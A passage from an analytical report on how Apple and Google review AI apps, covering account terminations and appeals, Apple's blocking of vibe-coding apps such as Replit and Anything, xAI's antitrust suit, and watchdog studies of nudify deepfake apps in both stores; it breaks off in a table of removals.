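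If a dispute over sexual content can end under the fraud clause, as Pocket Love's did, Apple's count of 360 removals for sexual content in 2025 understates how often it acts against such content, though a few cases aren't enough to estimate by how much.

### Billing and store listings

In April 2026, Apple briefly removed a much more popular AI app, Cal AI, over its billing. The app, which belongs to MyFitnessPal, estimates the calories in a photographed meal. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulled Cal AI for Deceptive Billing Design, Not External Payments*, Apple objected that the app bypassed the App Store's in-app purchase system, displayed a weekly price more prominently than the amount it would charge, and offered a free trial without making the automatic renewal clear.

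Apple's complaints about Cal AI's price and trial concern real harm to customers. Enforcing the in-app purchase rule also protects Apple's commission. A US court had forced Apple to allow links to outside payment, but apps like Cal AI still had to offer Apple's payment system as well. The removal therefore supports both the harm explanation and the business explanation. Apple's stated reasons didn't include the accuracy of the calorie estimates, the part of the app that depends on AI.

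Cal AI fixed the faults, returned to the store and was soon fourth in the health and fitness chart again. Apple had described each fault publicly, so Cal AI's developers knew what to change. Pocket Love's developer never got such a list, perhaps because a fault in a price display is easier to specify than a degree of sexual suggestiveness. Cal AI's large owner and the press attention may also have helped it.

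Many rejections are more mundane. Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a log by a developer who builds apps with AI coding tools, records 13 rejections by Apple and four by Google between 22 August and 23 November 2026. Seven of Apple's 13 concerned the store listing, such as "iPhone" in an app's name, "Android" in its release notes, or a price in a screenshot. One of the seven was only an automatic refusal of a name another app already had.

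The other problems included an iPhone app that didn't work properly on an iPad and a subscription price missing from the app. Caddora doesn't identify the apps or say which of them call a model, and none of the listed reasons concerns AI output. Apple puts its listing rules in the "Performance" section of the guidelines, so rejections like these help explain why so many of the total fall under that section.

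Apple enforced these rules inconsistently. On 3 November it rejected screenshots for mentioning a price or the word "free". Two weeks later Caddora found another of its screenshots live in the store with four references to a price or free trial. Reviewers will probably also treat similar chatbots differently, because chatbot output is much harder to check than the words on a screenshot.

### Shoemaker's criticism and Apple's case for discretion

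Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, blames the terminations partly on rules he wrote. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes him saying he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose" so that reviewers had room to judge new kinds of app and bad actors couldn't exploit a precise rulebook. Shoemaker still defends this flexibility, provided that reviewers tell developers what they saw. He says "the gray area becomes a trap" when reviewers don't do this and a developer can lose every app over a wrong guess.

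Shoemaker's example is an AI photo app whose developer received a 3.2(f) notice. Apple listed various kinds of manipulative behaviour but named no app, version, date or screenshot. A six-person team, which doesn't describe its product as an AI app, reports a similar experience in *Apple destroyed four years of work and never told us why* (2026). They asked six times what they had done wrong, and the App Review Board sent the same template twice. Apple did cite guideline 5.6.2, which requires accurate information about a developer's identity and business, but didn't tell them which information was wrong.

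Shoemaker also objects to App Review issuing these terminations itself. When he ran App Review, a separate fraud team issued them, and only for offences such as payment fraud or fake ratings. He says this changed around the middle of 2026, so the reviewers annoyed by a developer's repeated resubmissions now also decide whether that developer was dishonest.

If Shoemaker is right, this is a serious weakness, because a tired reviewer may mistake persistence for deceit. But he is judging from outside Apple, and Apple was already terminating accounts for repeated violations before mid-2026. PhotoMagic received its notice in January, and Apple's EU complaint report for 2020–21 lists repeated guideline violations as a reason for closing accounts. If anything changed recently, it was which team decides.

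Shoemaker had also claimed earlier, in a post described by mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*, that Apple's automated fraud enforcement was closing innocent developers' accounts. He alleged that some marketing agencies faked suspicious activity around a competitor's app to get it removed. Moving every termination back to a fraud team would not solve that problem unless the team examined the evidence and let the developer respond to it.

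Apple defends its discretion by saying that new apps raise questions its rules didn't foresee. Some developers also hide forbidden features or change an app after approval. If Apple told such a developer exactly how it had found a hidden nudify feature, the developer could hide it better next time. This is a good reason to keep detection methods secret, but a much weaker reason not to name the app or the type of violation, since a guilty developer already has that information and an innocent one needs it to reply.

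### How does an appeal work?

A developer whose app is rejected can reply to App Review, appeal to the App Review Board, or request an appointment to discuss the review. Apple offers appointments on Tuesdays and Thursdays, when available. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2021) reported that since June 2021 developers have been able to claim in an appeal that reviewers treated them unfairly, for instance because of political bias.

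After a termination, the developer can ask the Board to reinstate the account. Apple may accept a written improvement plan (5.6), but this is hard to write if the developer doesn't know what to improve.

Apple publishes results for three kinds of challenge:

| Type of challenge | Period | Challenges | Decisions reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal against an app's removal | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
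| Appeal against an account's termination | 2025 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| Complaint under EU platform rules | July 2020 to July 2025 | 211 | 22 | 10.4% |

The low rates may partly reflect appeals by real fraudsters, and a reversal doesn't always mean Apple made a mistake. Of the five EU reversals in the latest year, three came after developers gave Apple new information about how they had addressed violations. In the other two, Apple found evidence that supported keeping the accounts. Apple took about four days on average to process that year's EU complaints, but the six-person team waited more than three months for its final decision.

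Apple doesn't report how many developers appeal ordinary rejections or how many of them win. It reports how many submissions were approved after an initial rejection, but that total includes both apps that developers fixed and any that reviewers had misjudged. So there is no way to calculate how often Apple wrongly rejects AI apps.

Developers can also get a severe Google penalty reduced on appeal. Google suspended one of Caddora's Android apps for deceptive behaviour over an old screenshot of a payment page, and refused the first appeal. It accepted a later one on 26 November and changed the suspension to a removal, which doesn't count as a strike against the account. Google's published procedure allows only one appeal per enforcement action, so other developers may not get a second one.

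### Can EU law or a court help?

Developers based in the EU have additional rights under the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. A store must normally explain a restriction by citing specific facts, and give 30 days' notice before closing an account. It must run a complaints system, unless it is a small company, and name at least two outside mediators it is willing to work with. A mediator can help the two sides reach an agreement but can't order the store to reinstate an app. Apple's yearly report on complaints doesn't mention any mediation.

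Under an exception in the regulation, a store may close a developer's account without the 30 days' notice or a statement of reasons if it can show that the developer repeatedly broke its terms. Developers like PhotoMagic's, whom Apple accuses of repeated violations, could therefore lose their accounts without either protection.

The EU may also repeal the regulation through the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the EU's Digital Markets Act uses some of the regulation's definitions, so legislators would have to change that act too. The Parliament and Council were still negotiating in October 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a machine-written tracker.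 The Digital Services Act would still require platforms to give reasons for restricting content, and would let users take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions aren't binding.

Apple has told the UK competition regulator that it would not retaliate against developers for complaining. That may make developers more willing to speak publicly, but it doesn't give them an independent appeal.

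US courts have so far given developers little help. Musi, a music app that Apple had removed, lost its lawsuit in March 2026, as MacRumors' *Apple Wins Decisive Victory in Musi App Store Removal Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The judge also criticized Musi's lawyers for "making up facts", so Musi was not an ideal test case. But other developers accept the same basic agreement, which lets Apple stop offering an app with or without cause. Ex-Human will therefore find it hard to challenge the removals themselves. Its claim to the withheld $500,000 may be stronger, because that money comes from past sales.

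## Why did Apple block apps that write other apps?

In "vibe coding", a user describes software in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. Replit, Vibecode and Anything offer this service, and all had iPhone apps. By April 2026 Apple had held back updates to all three and removed Anything from its store twice. Apple cited guideline 2.5.2, the rule against downloaded code that changes what an app does. These apps also compete with Apple's programming tools, so the dispute is a good test of whether app review protects users or Apple's business.

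### What happens when an app builds an app?

Suppose someone who can't program asks Replit's iPhone app for a shopping list that two flatmates can edit. The app sends the request to Replit's servers, where a model writes the code. The phone shows the working list in a web view, a browser window embedded in Replit's own app. If the user asks for a bigger button, a new version soon appears.

Apple's reviewers have examined Replit's app but not the shopping list running inside it. Apple's review team argued that previews like this one add functionality it hasn't approved, according to Tech Newsday's *Apple restricts updates to AI “vibe coding” apps over App Store rules* (2026). Guideline 2.5.2 covers code that changes the functions of the app, "including other apps", and the shopping list is arguably another app.

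Apple doesn't review the preview, but to publish the list in the App Store, the user needs a developer account and has to submit the finished app for review, like any other developer.

Apple's rules leave room to argue that previews are allowed. Any app that opens a web page in a web view runs code that Apple hasn't reviewed, so Apple can't be applying 2.5.2 literally. Apple's developer licence permits the kind of downloaded code that web pages use, provided it doesn't change the app's "primary purpose". Replit can argue that previews meet this condition, because running generated apps is part of what it advertises. Apple also lets "creator" apps host casual games made by their users (1.2.1). The exemption in 2.5.2 for educational apps helps Replit less, because the downloaded code can't be "used for other purposes", such as building a product to sell.

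### From blocked updates to removal

The developers of Anything say that Apple approved their app in 2025 without raising concerns, then began blocking updates in December. Replit released an update in January 2026 and then none until May. The disputes became public in March, when The Information reported that Apple was holding back updates to Replit and Vibecode until the companies changed their apps.

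Apple wanted different changes from Replit and Vibecode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*. Apple expected to approve Replit's update if generated apps opened in an external browser instead of inside Replit. Reviewers indicated they would probably approve Vibecode's update if the app could no longer make software for Apple devices. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

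Apple told MacRumors that it has no rules specifically against vibe coding, and pointed to guideline 2.5.2. Apple had started to apply this existing rule to apps it had previously approved. ConductAtlas detected no material change to the guidelines between 6 March and 19 April, and 2.5.2 is not among the June changes listed in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

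The vibe coding app Anything fared worst. Its developers tried four technical approaches to satisfy Apple, which rejected them all and removed the app on 26 March, according to 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026) reports that Apple told co-founder Dhruv Amin the app violated guideline 2.5.2. Apple later reinstated the app and removed it again a few days after that.

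Anything responded by letting people order an iPhone app by text message, which it then built in the cloud. In December 2026 it announced that it was closing its app builder. El Khyat (2026) reports in *This $100 million AI startup is shutting down its app builder* that editing will end on 11 December and hosting on 4 January 2027. Anything is encouraging its customers to move to Replit. It gave no reason for the closure, so it is unclear whether Apple's removals caused it.

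At an event on 30 April, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that the app downloads new code after approval and said he was willing to prove it in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). The disagreement may partly be about what counts as downloading code. Replit can run a generated app on its own servers, but a web view still has to download and run the code that draws the page. Masad also complained that Apple gave no clear feedback on repeated submissions, but Apple told The Information that it had stayed in consistent contact with the developer.

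Masad announced on 15 May that Replit had "worked things out with Apple" and released its first iPhone update in four months. AppleInsider noted that neither company had explained whether the previews had changed. Its article doesn't mention Vibecode, and it is unclear whether that company accepted Apple's condition.

Replit threatened to sue but no longer needed to once Apple approved the update. Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Takedown Lawsuit Explained* describes a suit by the developer of a removed coding app, but it doesn't identify the court or fully name the plaintiff, so it is weak evidence that such a suit exists. Any developer who did sue would face the Musi ruling, which upheld Apple's right to drop an app without cause. Gadget Hacks also cites an earlier California case in which a judge found that Apple has "considerable discretion" over its store and dismissed a video-editing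 developer's contract and antitrust claims.

### How much safer is an external browser?

Apple has a reasonable security argument. Review would mean little if an approved app could turn into any other app. A dishonest developer could submit a supposed coding tool and then use its preview window to show a casino or a fake bank to people who had never asked for code.

The danger is much smaller when people preview software they have just asked a model to write. The model might write insecure code, but at that stage there are usually no other users whose data could leak. Apple could have tried to distinguish between the two cases, for instance by letting only the person who wrote the prompt preview the result. That would be harder to enforce than a ban, because the developer's server decides what each user sees.

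Replit's reported fix moves the same generated software from a window inside its app to a browser such as Safari. The browser engine would usually be the same too, because Apple requires apps that browse the web to use its WebKit engine unless they have special permission (2.5.6). Moving the preview reduces some risks but not others:

| Risk from a generated app | Preview inside the builder app | Same page in Safari |
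|---|---|---|
| It uses phone functions or data that the builder app has made available to it | Possible | No, it gets only what Safari offers websites |
| It looks like part of an app that Apple reviewed | Likely | Less likely, because Safari shows the web address |
| It asks for a password and sends it to a stranger | Possible | Possible |
| It stores its users' data insecurely | Possible | Possible |
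| It displays material that Apple bans from apps | Possible | Possible, but outside the approved app |

How much moving previews to Safari protects users therefore depends on what the builder app lets the preview do. The benefit would be considerable if the app passed on its own access to the camera or contacts, but if Replit's web view gave generated pages no special access to the phone, the move would add little protection beyond a visible web address. The move also helps Apple for a reason largely unrelated to users' safety, since whatever appears in Safari is no longer part of an app that Apple approved. This fits the explanation that review moves responsibility away from the store.

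The same reasoning might explain why Apple asked more of Vibecode. Safari can't run software written for the iPhone, so Vibecode couldn't move previews of that software to an external browser. But Apple could have asked Vibecode to remove only the preview and let it keep building iPhone apps, because reviewers would examine those apps before they entered the store. If the reports are accurate, Apple's condition went further than the security argument requires.

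Apple's treatment of Anything is also hard to explain. According to Gadget Hacks, Amin's team tried moving part of the process into a browser window, but Apple rejected the update and later removed the app. Gadget Hacks doesn't specify whether the window opened inside or outside the app. If it opened outside, Apple rejected roughly the same change it reportedly wanted from Replit, but if it opened inside, Apple treated the two companies consistently.

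Apple does allow unreviewed software on iPhones by another route. In its guidelines, it suggests that people who only want to show an app to family and friends install it on a device for free using Xcode, Apple's program for writing iPhone and Mac software. No one reviews an app installed this way, whether a person or a model wrote it. It still differs in security from code running inside another app, because the phone treats it as a separate app that must request its own permissions. Apple's objection is therefore best understood as applying to unreviewed code running inside a reviewed app, rather than to all unreviewed code that reaches users.

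### What would Apple gain by blocking them?

In February 2026 Apple added agentic coding to Xcode, which runs on Macs, so models from OpenAI and Anthropic can plan a change, edit the files and test the result with little supervision. Replit and its competitors do a similar job for people who have no Mac and have never opened Xcode.

MacRumors reported that some developers believe Apple wants to steer them towards its own tools, which would make it harder to switch to other platforms. According to the newsletter The AI Colony, Masad believes Apple felt threatened after Replit introduced iPhone app building in December and charts began to circulate showing how many apps were entering the store through it. The technology news site The Decoder also described the blocks as aimed at potential competition. Replit fell from first to third among free developer tools in Apple's store and attributed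 the drop partly to being unable to release updates.

The timing fits Masad's theory, since Apple began blocking Anything's updates the same month. But it fits the security explanation almost as well. Once these tools could make iPhone software, their previews may have started running code with more access to the phone. Their growing popularity would also have given reviewers more reason to look at them closely.

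If Apple acted out of self-interest, it was more likely protecting its control over how people make iPhone software than its commissions. Xcode is free, so Apple doesn't lose a sale when someone uses Replit instead. Apple earns an annual fee from each new developer who publishes in its store, and a commission if the app sells subscriptions, but it earns neither from an app that people use on the web. A company trying to protect that income would want Vibecode to make more iPhone apps and fewer web apps, but Apple reportedly asked it to stop making software for Apple devices. Sending Replit's previews to Safari also gets users more used to software that doesn't need the store.

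Apple may also have wanted fewer submissions. New releases in the App Store doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Apple said at its June developer conference that developers were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). That figure doesn't show an increase, since submissions already averaged about 1,039 an hour in 2025.

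Blocking a few iPhone apps would be a poor way to reduce submissions, because people can build the same software on a computer. Apple's June rule against lookalike apps deals with unwanted submissions more directly.

Replit's May release is evidence against both of these motives. A promotion tied to it invited users to import projects from the competing builders Lovable, Base44 and V0 and turn them into mobile apps. If Apple wanted to stop people from making iPhone apps with Replit, it mostly gave up that aim when it approved the update.

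### xAI's antitrust suit

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has made a different accusation of self-interest. In August 2025, xAI and its sister company X Corp. sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple had given ChatGPT an exclusive place in the iPhone's software and had favoured it over rival chatbots in the App Store's rankings and recommendations. Their theory of Apple's motive resembles Masad's. They argued that powerful AI apps could take over many functions of a phone, which would make customers less dependent on the iPhone.

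The suit concerns how Apple promotes apps, not their code or removal. Apple can hurt an app without rejecting it by ranking it lower. But a high ranking for ChatGPT doesn't prove favouritism, because ChatGPT is very popular. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, reached the top of Apple's free chart in the US in January 2025, months after Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI. So a rival could still come first, though Apple might have treated Grok differently from DeepSeek.

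The judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit in autumn 2025, which let the case continue but did not establish that the allegations were true. To prove favouritism in the rankings, xAI would need Apple's records of how it calculated them and whether anyone adjusted them by hand. Apple's separate dispute with xAI over sexual images made by Grok was about harmful content, so it provides little evidence about the rankings.

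### What would separate security from self-interest?

The best public comparison would be between coding apps that preview software in the same way but make different products. Apple had approved Lovable by early May, while it was still blocking Replit. If Lovable ran generated software inside its app, as Replit did, Apple would struggle to justify treating the two differently under guideline 2.5.2. If Lovable opened its previews in a browser, the approval would support Apple's account. A researcher could settle this by installing the versions that were in the store at the time and recording where each one ran the generated code.

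It would also help to know whether a preview has ever harmed anyone. Apple mentioned safety in its statement to MacRumors but gave no example of a preview stealing data or deceiving a user. The rule can be sensible even if no one has been hurt, but documented attacks would explain why Apple began enforcing it when it did.

In 2021 Apple updated Swift Playgrounds, its own app for learning to program, so that people could write an app on an iPad, run it there and submit it to the App Store. Swift Playgrounds fits the educational exemption better than Replit does, because Apple designed it for teaching and its users can see and edit all the code. But it also shows that Apple thinks software can be built and run safely within an app. Apple could publish the conditions under which competitors may do the same.

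Google Play's rules on downloaded code are more permissive than Apple's. Google's policy on device and network abuse prohibits apps from downloading executable code from outside Google Play, but exempts code that has only indirect access to Android's functions, such as the JavaScript in a web view. The developer must still ensure that this code follows Google's other policies. As written, the policy would allow a web preview like Replit's but prohibit a builder app from downloading and running a complete Android program. Reports of Apple's dispute mention no similar action by Google against Replit or Vibecode. Anything isn't a useful comparison because it was still describing Android apps as "coming" in mid-2026.

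Google also has a business reason to obstruct these companies, since it makes Android's main programming tool and offers AI models that write software. Its more permissive rule suggests that a store can address the main security risk without banning every preview. The comparison is imperfect because Google would gain less from blocking a coding app, which Android users could still install from outside Google Play. iPhone developers can't avoid 2.5.2 by distributing outside the App Store, because Apple also applies the rule when it notarizes apps.

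Apple's internal messages from late 2025 would be better evidence than any of these comparisons, because they would show whether its security staff had raised the problem or managers had discussed Replit as a competitor. A lawsuit by Replit might have forced Apple to produce them. The US Justice Department's 2024 antitrust case against Apple is still moving towards trial, but it concerns Apple's control of the iPhone more generally and may never address how Apple enforced this rule.

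## Has review kept sexual deepfake tools out of the stores?

Nudify apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude or in a sexual scene, are the best available test of whether app review prevents harm. Apple and Google both ban these apps, so whether they belong in the stores is not in dispute. Outsiders have also searched for them repeatedly.

In an early case, in 2024, 404 Media found AI image apps in Apple's store whose ads promised nude pictures of people who hadn't consented. Apple removed three apps, but only after the reporters sent it links to the apps and their ads. 404 Media took this as a sign that Apple couldn't find such apps itself, although Apple may not have looked.

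### What did searches of the stores find?

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched both stores three times in 2026. It published its first results on 27 January in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Its researchers searched each store for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that CNBC had shared.

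The researchers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, so the tests harmed no real person. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman to image and video generators and asked the apps to undress her. With face-swap apps, they tried to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features. If an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen, so part of the count seems to rest on what apps offered rather than what they produced.

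One investigation found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps in total.

The second study, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, followed on 15 April. This time the researchers used new accounts and a fixed procedure. They searched each store for seven terms, from "nudify" and "deepnude" to the more innocent "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each term. About 40% of the apps in each store's results could depict a woman as nude or scantily clad.

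The third study, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (19 October 2026), used four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in each store. One account in each store had parental controls turned on.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | Top results for terms such as "nudify", plus apps from CNBC's list | Top 10 results for each of 7 terms | First 15 results for each of 14 terms, some of them blocked |
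| Nudify apps in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of 46 tested | 135 in the two stores together |
| Nudify apps on Google Play | 55 | 20 of 49 tested | (included above) |
| Downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) puts the April total at around 38 apps. This figure adds the two stores' counts, so an app found in both counts twice.

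The researchers used twice as many search terms in October and tested more results for each, so the higher total doesn't mean that the number of nudify apps more than tripled in six months. Some of the new terms, such as "AI photo editor", lead to many ordinary apps. The total also includes apps that could only add a bikini or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). The apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, so the list probably includes some very popular photo and video editors that most people use for other things. None of the three studies measured how often people used the apps to undress someone.

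### Where is the line between a nudify app and a photo editor?

The Tech Transparency Project and the developers disagree partly over whether apps that put women in bikinis break the rules. When the group retested two apps from its January study for the April one, they no longer produced nudes, but both would still put a woman in a bikini. The group believes this violates Google's ban on apps that "degrade or objectify people". The developer of Kindroid, a companion app that refused to provide a topless picture but provided one in a bikini, replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for another app, Reface, said that Google had investigated the app after the January study and found that it complied with every policy.

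If that is right, some apps stayed in the stores because Google interprets its rule more narrowly than the researchers do, not because it failed to enforce the rule. The dispute doesn't affect the many apps the researchers found that produced full nudity on request.

A university study avoids the problem by testing only for nudity. Alaa Daffalla, Sarah Chao and Eric Zeng identified 420 face-swap apps and tested the 155 that met their criteria, using four images, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report. Of these, 109 apps (70%) produced a nude face swap with all four images. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that another 16 refused some attempts but not all. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) cites this study as showing that 70% of the services had no technical safeguards, though some may have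 had safeguards that failed on all four images.

This study is stronger evidence than the searches in one respect, because the Tech Transparency Project looked mostly where nudify apps were likely to be, while the university researchers tested a whole category of apps that people mostly use for jokes. About 30 of those apps refused every attempt, so a small developer can evidently block this use. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying models weren't designed to prevent it, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

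Each of the 109 apps failed every time, so a reviewer would probably have caught it with one attempt using a similar image, unless the developer had changed the app after review.

### Age ratings, ads and search suggestions

Thirty-one of the nudify apps in the April study were rated suitable for minors. Ratings also differed between stores. In January, the video app DreamFace was rated for ages 9 and up in Apple's store and 13 and up on Google Play, while the face-swap app RemakeFace was rated for ages 17 and up in Apple's store and for everyone on Google Play.

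Both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them about their apps. Google responded to the April study by pointing out that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play. But parental controls depend on those ratings, whoever sets them. In the October study, 24 nudify apps in Apple's store and 51 on Google Play were available to the accounts with parental controls, according to Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), an article on a Hungarian site about children and screens. The controls also required a parent to approve each download, but a parent who relied on the rating would have had no reason to refuse.

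The stores also promoted some of the apps. In April, an ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the seven Apple searches. Apple sells and places all the ads in its store, and it prohibits ads that promote "adult-oriented themes", so these apps had got past both its advertising rules and app review. Two of the Google searches returned a row of sponsored apps, one of which had a template that openly offered to remove a real person's clothes. Apple's automatic search suggestions led the researchers to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

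By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". This makes nudify apps harder to find by accident, but the other search terms still led to them, and both stores still showed ads for them to the teenage accounts.

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may have been less vigilant because they earn money from these apps. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) mistakenly describes the $3.9 billion in the October study as Apple's and Google's own revenue, when it is what the apps earned. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and much of that probably came from customers who never used the apps to undress anyone. For the apps in the April study, the stores' combined share would be at most about $37 million over the apps' lifetimes, plus whatever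 the stores earned from ads.

These cases only weakly support the explanation that review protects the store owner's business. Apple and Google did profit from many of these apps, but they gave up that income soon after being asked about them. In January, Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several. It seems more likely that neither company was checking its own search results and ads.

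### A consent screen that protected the wrong person

When a researcher in the April study uploaded a picture of a clothed woman to one wrapper app, the app showed a notice that xAI, the company behind Grok, might process the user's chats and images. The researcher tapped "continue", asked for a topless version and got one. The notice gave the user much of the information that Apple's rule on third-party AI requires. But in real use the person at risk would be the woman in the photo, and nobody would ask for her consent.

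The app's developer said they "had no idea" the model could produce such extreme content. They tightened the moderation settings, changed the app's name and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+. When the researchers tested xAI's own Grok app, it blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded pictures. A wrapper app can evidently be less safe than the provider's own app, so a store can't assume the provider has already dealt with the problem.

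Several other developers fixed their apps after hearing from the researchers. The Polish developer of a dressing-up app with over 10 million downloads agreed that it "should not behave in this way" and released a stricter Android version the same day, though the iPhone version needed more work. Collart, an image and video generator, produced nude videos in January but refused a similar prompt in March. Its developer told the researchers that it had been adding outside moderation tools, including one from OpenAI. If a reviewer had run the same test, these developers could have made their changes before release.

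### Apps that hid the tool from reviewers

Most of the apps described so far made little effort to hide what they could do. *Advertised by Design*, a report by Paul Bouchaud for the nonprofit research group AI Forensics, describes a network of apps that concealed their purpose. They posed as everyday services, such as pet-portrait makers or language tutors, but showed some users a tool for making sexual images from uploaded photos. WIRED published its own investigation of the network on 2 November 2026.

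Bouchaud found 444 linked app records, but 林 explains that the apps were not all in the stores at the same time. On 11 September 2026, 27 of them were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. Bouchaud believes a single operator ran the whole network and treated the apps as disposable. According to WIRED, the operator seems to have been publishing them for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week.

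The network was small compared with the apps in the other studies. Its 27 apps on Google Play had a little over 350,000 downloads between them, according to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026). But the content was extreme and included templates that depicted sexual assault. Many of the apps were rated suitable for all ages. One user had warned in a Google Play review that an app with over 100,000 downloads contained templates for child sexual abuse material and didn't check users' ages.

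Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it details of the network. It told WIRED that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them", and that their developers had later replaced the approved content with pornography. Google didn't comment, but it had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it.

Apple's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers added the sexual tools after approval or hid them during review. If the developers hid them, the apps broke Apple's existing ban on hidden features, and the reviewers missed the violation.

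The bait-and-switch explanation also covers only some of the known cases. Apple's statement about the October study called bait-and-switch a "malicious tactic" too. But the first two studies found most of their apps through ordinary searches, and many of these apps undressed the test picture at the first request. Some may also have changed after review, but anyone at Apple who looked at the store's results for "nudify" could have found them.

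### Would stricter wording help?

Apple announced its revision of 16 October, which names nonconsensual intimate imagery, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October study. Apple had probably started on some of the revision's seven changes before then, since three days is a short time to prepare them all.

Tsai, a Mac developer who blogs about Apple, objected that Apple was "strengthening" its guidelines after admitting that they already banned such apps. He argued that app review can't prevent bait-and-switch and that reviewers "can only police deceptive behavior after the fact". Meanwhile, he added, honest developers get stuck in review or lose their accounts.

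Tsai is right about developers who set out to deceive. The operator of a network of disposable apps already knew the apps broke the rules, and so hid what they did. WIRED was still finding similar apps and ads as it finished its investigation, about two weeks after Apple's revision. Two weeks is too short to judge a new rule, but this operator ignored the old wording and has no obvious reason to obey the new one.

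The objection is weaker for careless developers. The makers of a face-swap app may never have thought about nude images, or may have assumed that Apple's moderation rules for "user-generated content" didn't apply to a picture someone makes in private. The October wording makes that much harder to assume. Several developers strengthened their filters after one email from a watchdog group, so a clear rule that reviewers tested apps against might persuade many more to do the same. Careless developers may be the larger problem, since most of the face-swap apps in the university study failed.

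Even if Tsai is right about policing after the fact, the stores can still do a lot. Bouchaud identified over 84,000 ads on Meta's platforms since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern. Meta makes its ads publicly searchable, so Apple and Google could search them too. They could also install the apps as ordinary customers would, at random times after approval. Google tests listed AI apps repeatedly, which may be why it removed most of this network before WIRED asked, though Google hasn't explained how it found the apps.

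Meta could help too. It told WIRED that it had blocked 209 apps from advertising, and in 2025 it said it would share the web addresses of nudify services with other technology companies. It isn't clear whether Apple or Google received any addresses connected with this network.

### How many such apps did the stores refuse?

These studies count only apps that got into the stores. They can't count the apps that reviewers turned away, so they can't measure how often review succeeds. If Google had let in the 55 nudify apps that the researchers found in January and refused 495 others, review would have stopped 90% of those submitted. If Google had refused only five, review would have stopped about 8%, and the researchers would still have found the same 55 apps.

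The AI Forensics records don't show whether review kept these tools out of the stores. Only 48 listings from 444 records were in the stores on 11 September, but Apple or Google may have removed the others, the operator may have withdrawn them, or some may never have been approved. Apple and Google could answer the question from their own records, but Apple's published totals don't count nudify apps separately.

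The studies also can't show what users do when an app disappears. Many nudify services are websites, which app review doesn't cover. In one investigation of ads on Meta's platforms, Indicator found that most of the advertisers sent people to websites, while only three sent them to apps in Apple's and Google's stores. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one link to a nudify service in the first 20 results for each of three obvious search terms.

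Users also recruit each other. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit communities with 17,386 users, of whom 1,543 had mentioned a commercial nudify service. About two-thirds of those 1,543 had also posted a referral link. When a store removes an app, its users can easily find a replacement in such a forum.

Removing an app may still reduce harm. A teenager who wouldn't look for a nudify website might try a feature in a face-swap app already on their phone, and a parent is more likely to trust an app with a child-friendly rating from Apple or Google than an unfamiliar site. A researcher could test this by comparing visits to nudify websites before and after a large removal, such as the one in January. If visits rose by about as much as use of the apps fell, the removals mostly shifted use from apps to websites.

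Removal doesn't necessarily stop existing users either. In the October study, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on the test phones. Removal had only blocked new downloads, and the developer's server could still respond to requests from any phone that already had the app.

### How many removals followed outside notice?

Most of the nudify app removals that can be counted came after a journalist or researcher had contacted the company:

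| Who gave notice | Apps Apple removed | Apps Google removed |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, 2024 | 3 | No number reported |
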